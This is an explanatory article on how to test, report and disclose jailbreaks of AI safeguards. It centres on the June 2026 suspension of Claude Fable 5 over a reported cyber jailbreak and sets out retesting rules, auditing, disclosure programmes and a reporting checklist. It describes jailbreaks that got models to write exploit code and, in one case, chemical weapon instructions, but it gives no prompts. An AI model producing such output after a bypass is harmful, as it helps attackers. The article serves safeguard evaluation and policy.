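Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter didn't detail its security concern, but that the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Bloomberg's Ghaffary and Eastland also trace the dispute to officials' concerns that people could get around the safeguards.

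Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company was defending its own product, but it has some outside support. According to Axios, the security expert Katie Moussouris saw Amazon's findings and considered the prompts defensive work.

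The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this one known technique, and the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often.

No agreed standard existed for how serious a bypass had to be before the government should act. Anthropic has since drafted one for cyber jailbreaks, with levels from 0 to 4. Anthropic says the level depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy the jailbreak is to obtain and to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 overall.

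Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm it could do, but it ties the jailbreak's rating to the weakest safeguards in the industry. If one developer released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the ratings for jailbreaks of every similar model could drop to zero, even though the world had become more dangerous. Developers and governments therefore also need a fixed danger level, as they do when judging open-weight releases.

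### When to stop and when to test again

Before release, the evaluator can stop testing as soon as a result refutes the claim. Otherwise, testing should continue until all the planned testers have used their allotted hours, even if the search looks unpromising.

Repeating the test after each repair gives a false claim more chances to pass. With the 29 testers in the earlier worked claim, a false claim can have a 4.7% chance of passing a single test. If the developer makes ten repairs that achieve nothing and runs a new test after each, the chance that at least one test finds no jailbreak is about 38%. A developer who published only that test would appear to have proved its claim, so the report has to include every round.

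Results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends listing the conditions under which each finding holds and having the finding expire automatically when one of them changes.

| Change | What to run again |
| --- | --- |
| A new model, or further training of the old one | All tests, including adaptive attacks |
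| A retrained or loosened filter | Known jailbreaks, new adaptive attacks in the domains it covers, and harmless requests |
| A new tool, scaffold or system prompt | Tests of the affected configurations, with attacks adapted to them |
| A new attack, or a leak of details about the safeguards | That attack and its variations, on every system that may share the weakness |
| Better or cheaper ways to alter published weights | Fine-tuning and abliteration with the new methods |

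Developers can automate some retesting. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, proposes that model updates, prompt changes and agent reconfigurations should automatically trigger a set of predefined attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. These attacks would catch old weaknesses that return, but not new ones.

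A safeguard's test results may not hold after its filter changes. In July, FAR.AI published a test of Claude Fable 5 that found no universal jailbreak for biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI's result therefore applies to the stricter filter, and somebody would have to repeat the test to find out whether the looser one resists as well.

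### Who should test

Developers can test more often than anyone else and with full access, but they benefit when their safeguards test well. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' claims using non-public information. These auditors would disclose financial ties, choose their own measures, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Their paper describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

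Outside testers also need some power over what happens to their findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers. He and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how serious the findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI would benefit from stronger rules on outside testing, but Gleave is describing direct experience.

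### What to publish and what to report privately

Researchers who find a working jailbreak for dangerous material should report it to the developer privately, because publishing it before a fix would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that private reporting is often impossible. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers must be accepted into a reward programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received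 only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar terms for other kinds of harm. Under their proposal, full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, and could inform governments and other developers at any time. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how long fixes take.

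Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of attacks. Even if fixes do take that long, Google would learn from a private report what to work on. A private report can't lead to a fix for existing copies of an open-weight model, but researchers can publish how little it takes to break the safeguards without publishing the method.

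### What regulators and system cards ask readers to accept

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, has a 2025 chapter on safety and security that requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Developers must also take account of how they release the model, so the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters that run only on its own servers. But the code sets no maximum bypass rate or minimum attack cost, so developers still have to justify what they consider sufficient.

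OpenAI's recent documents vary in how much they help a reader judge whether a safeguard is good enough. Its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol discloses AISI's successes in each round, the extra information the testers had, and how well one jailbreak worked with the safeguards on and off. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a refusal rate on its own set of cyber jailbreaks. That rate is useful for comparing Astra with its predecessor, but it doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to break the model.

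Even the word "jailbreak" needs a definition. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that getting the model past its conversational refusals didn't count, because a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Franco (2026), an automated test of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, avoids some of this ambiguity by stating that it used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least two of three judge models confirmed it.

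For a reader to judge a safeguard test, the report must state:

- the claim, including the attacker's access, skill and budget, and the threshold the developer set before testing
- the exact system tested, including the model version, system prompt, reasoning level, tools, filters and type of account
- the number and source of the requests, what counted as success, and how often the graders were wrong
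- which attacks the testers adapted to this safeguard, and what they tried that failed
- who tested, for how long, with what information, who paid them, and who could block publication
- the bypass rate of the best single attack and of all attacks combined, with the number of tries, the uncertainty and the cost
- how often the system refused harmless requests
- the results of every round, including those before repairs, and any weaknesses that remain
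- for open weights, what the model could do after fine-tuning and abliteration
- what the developer decided, and which changes would make the result out of date
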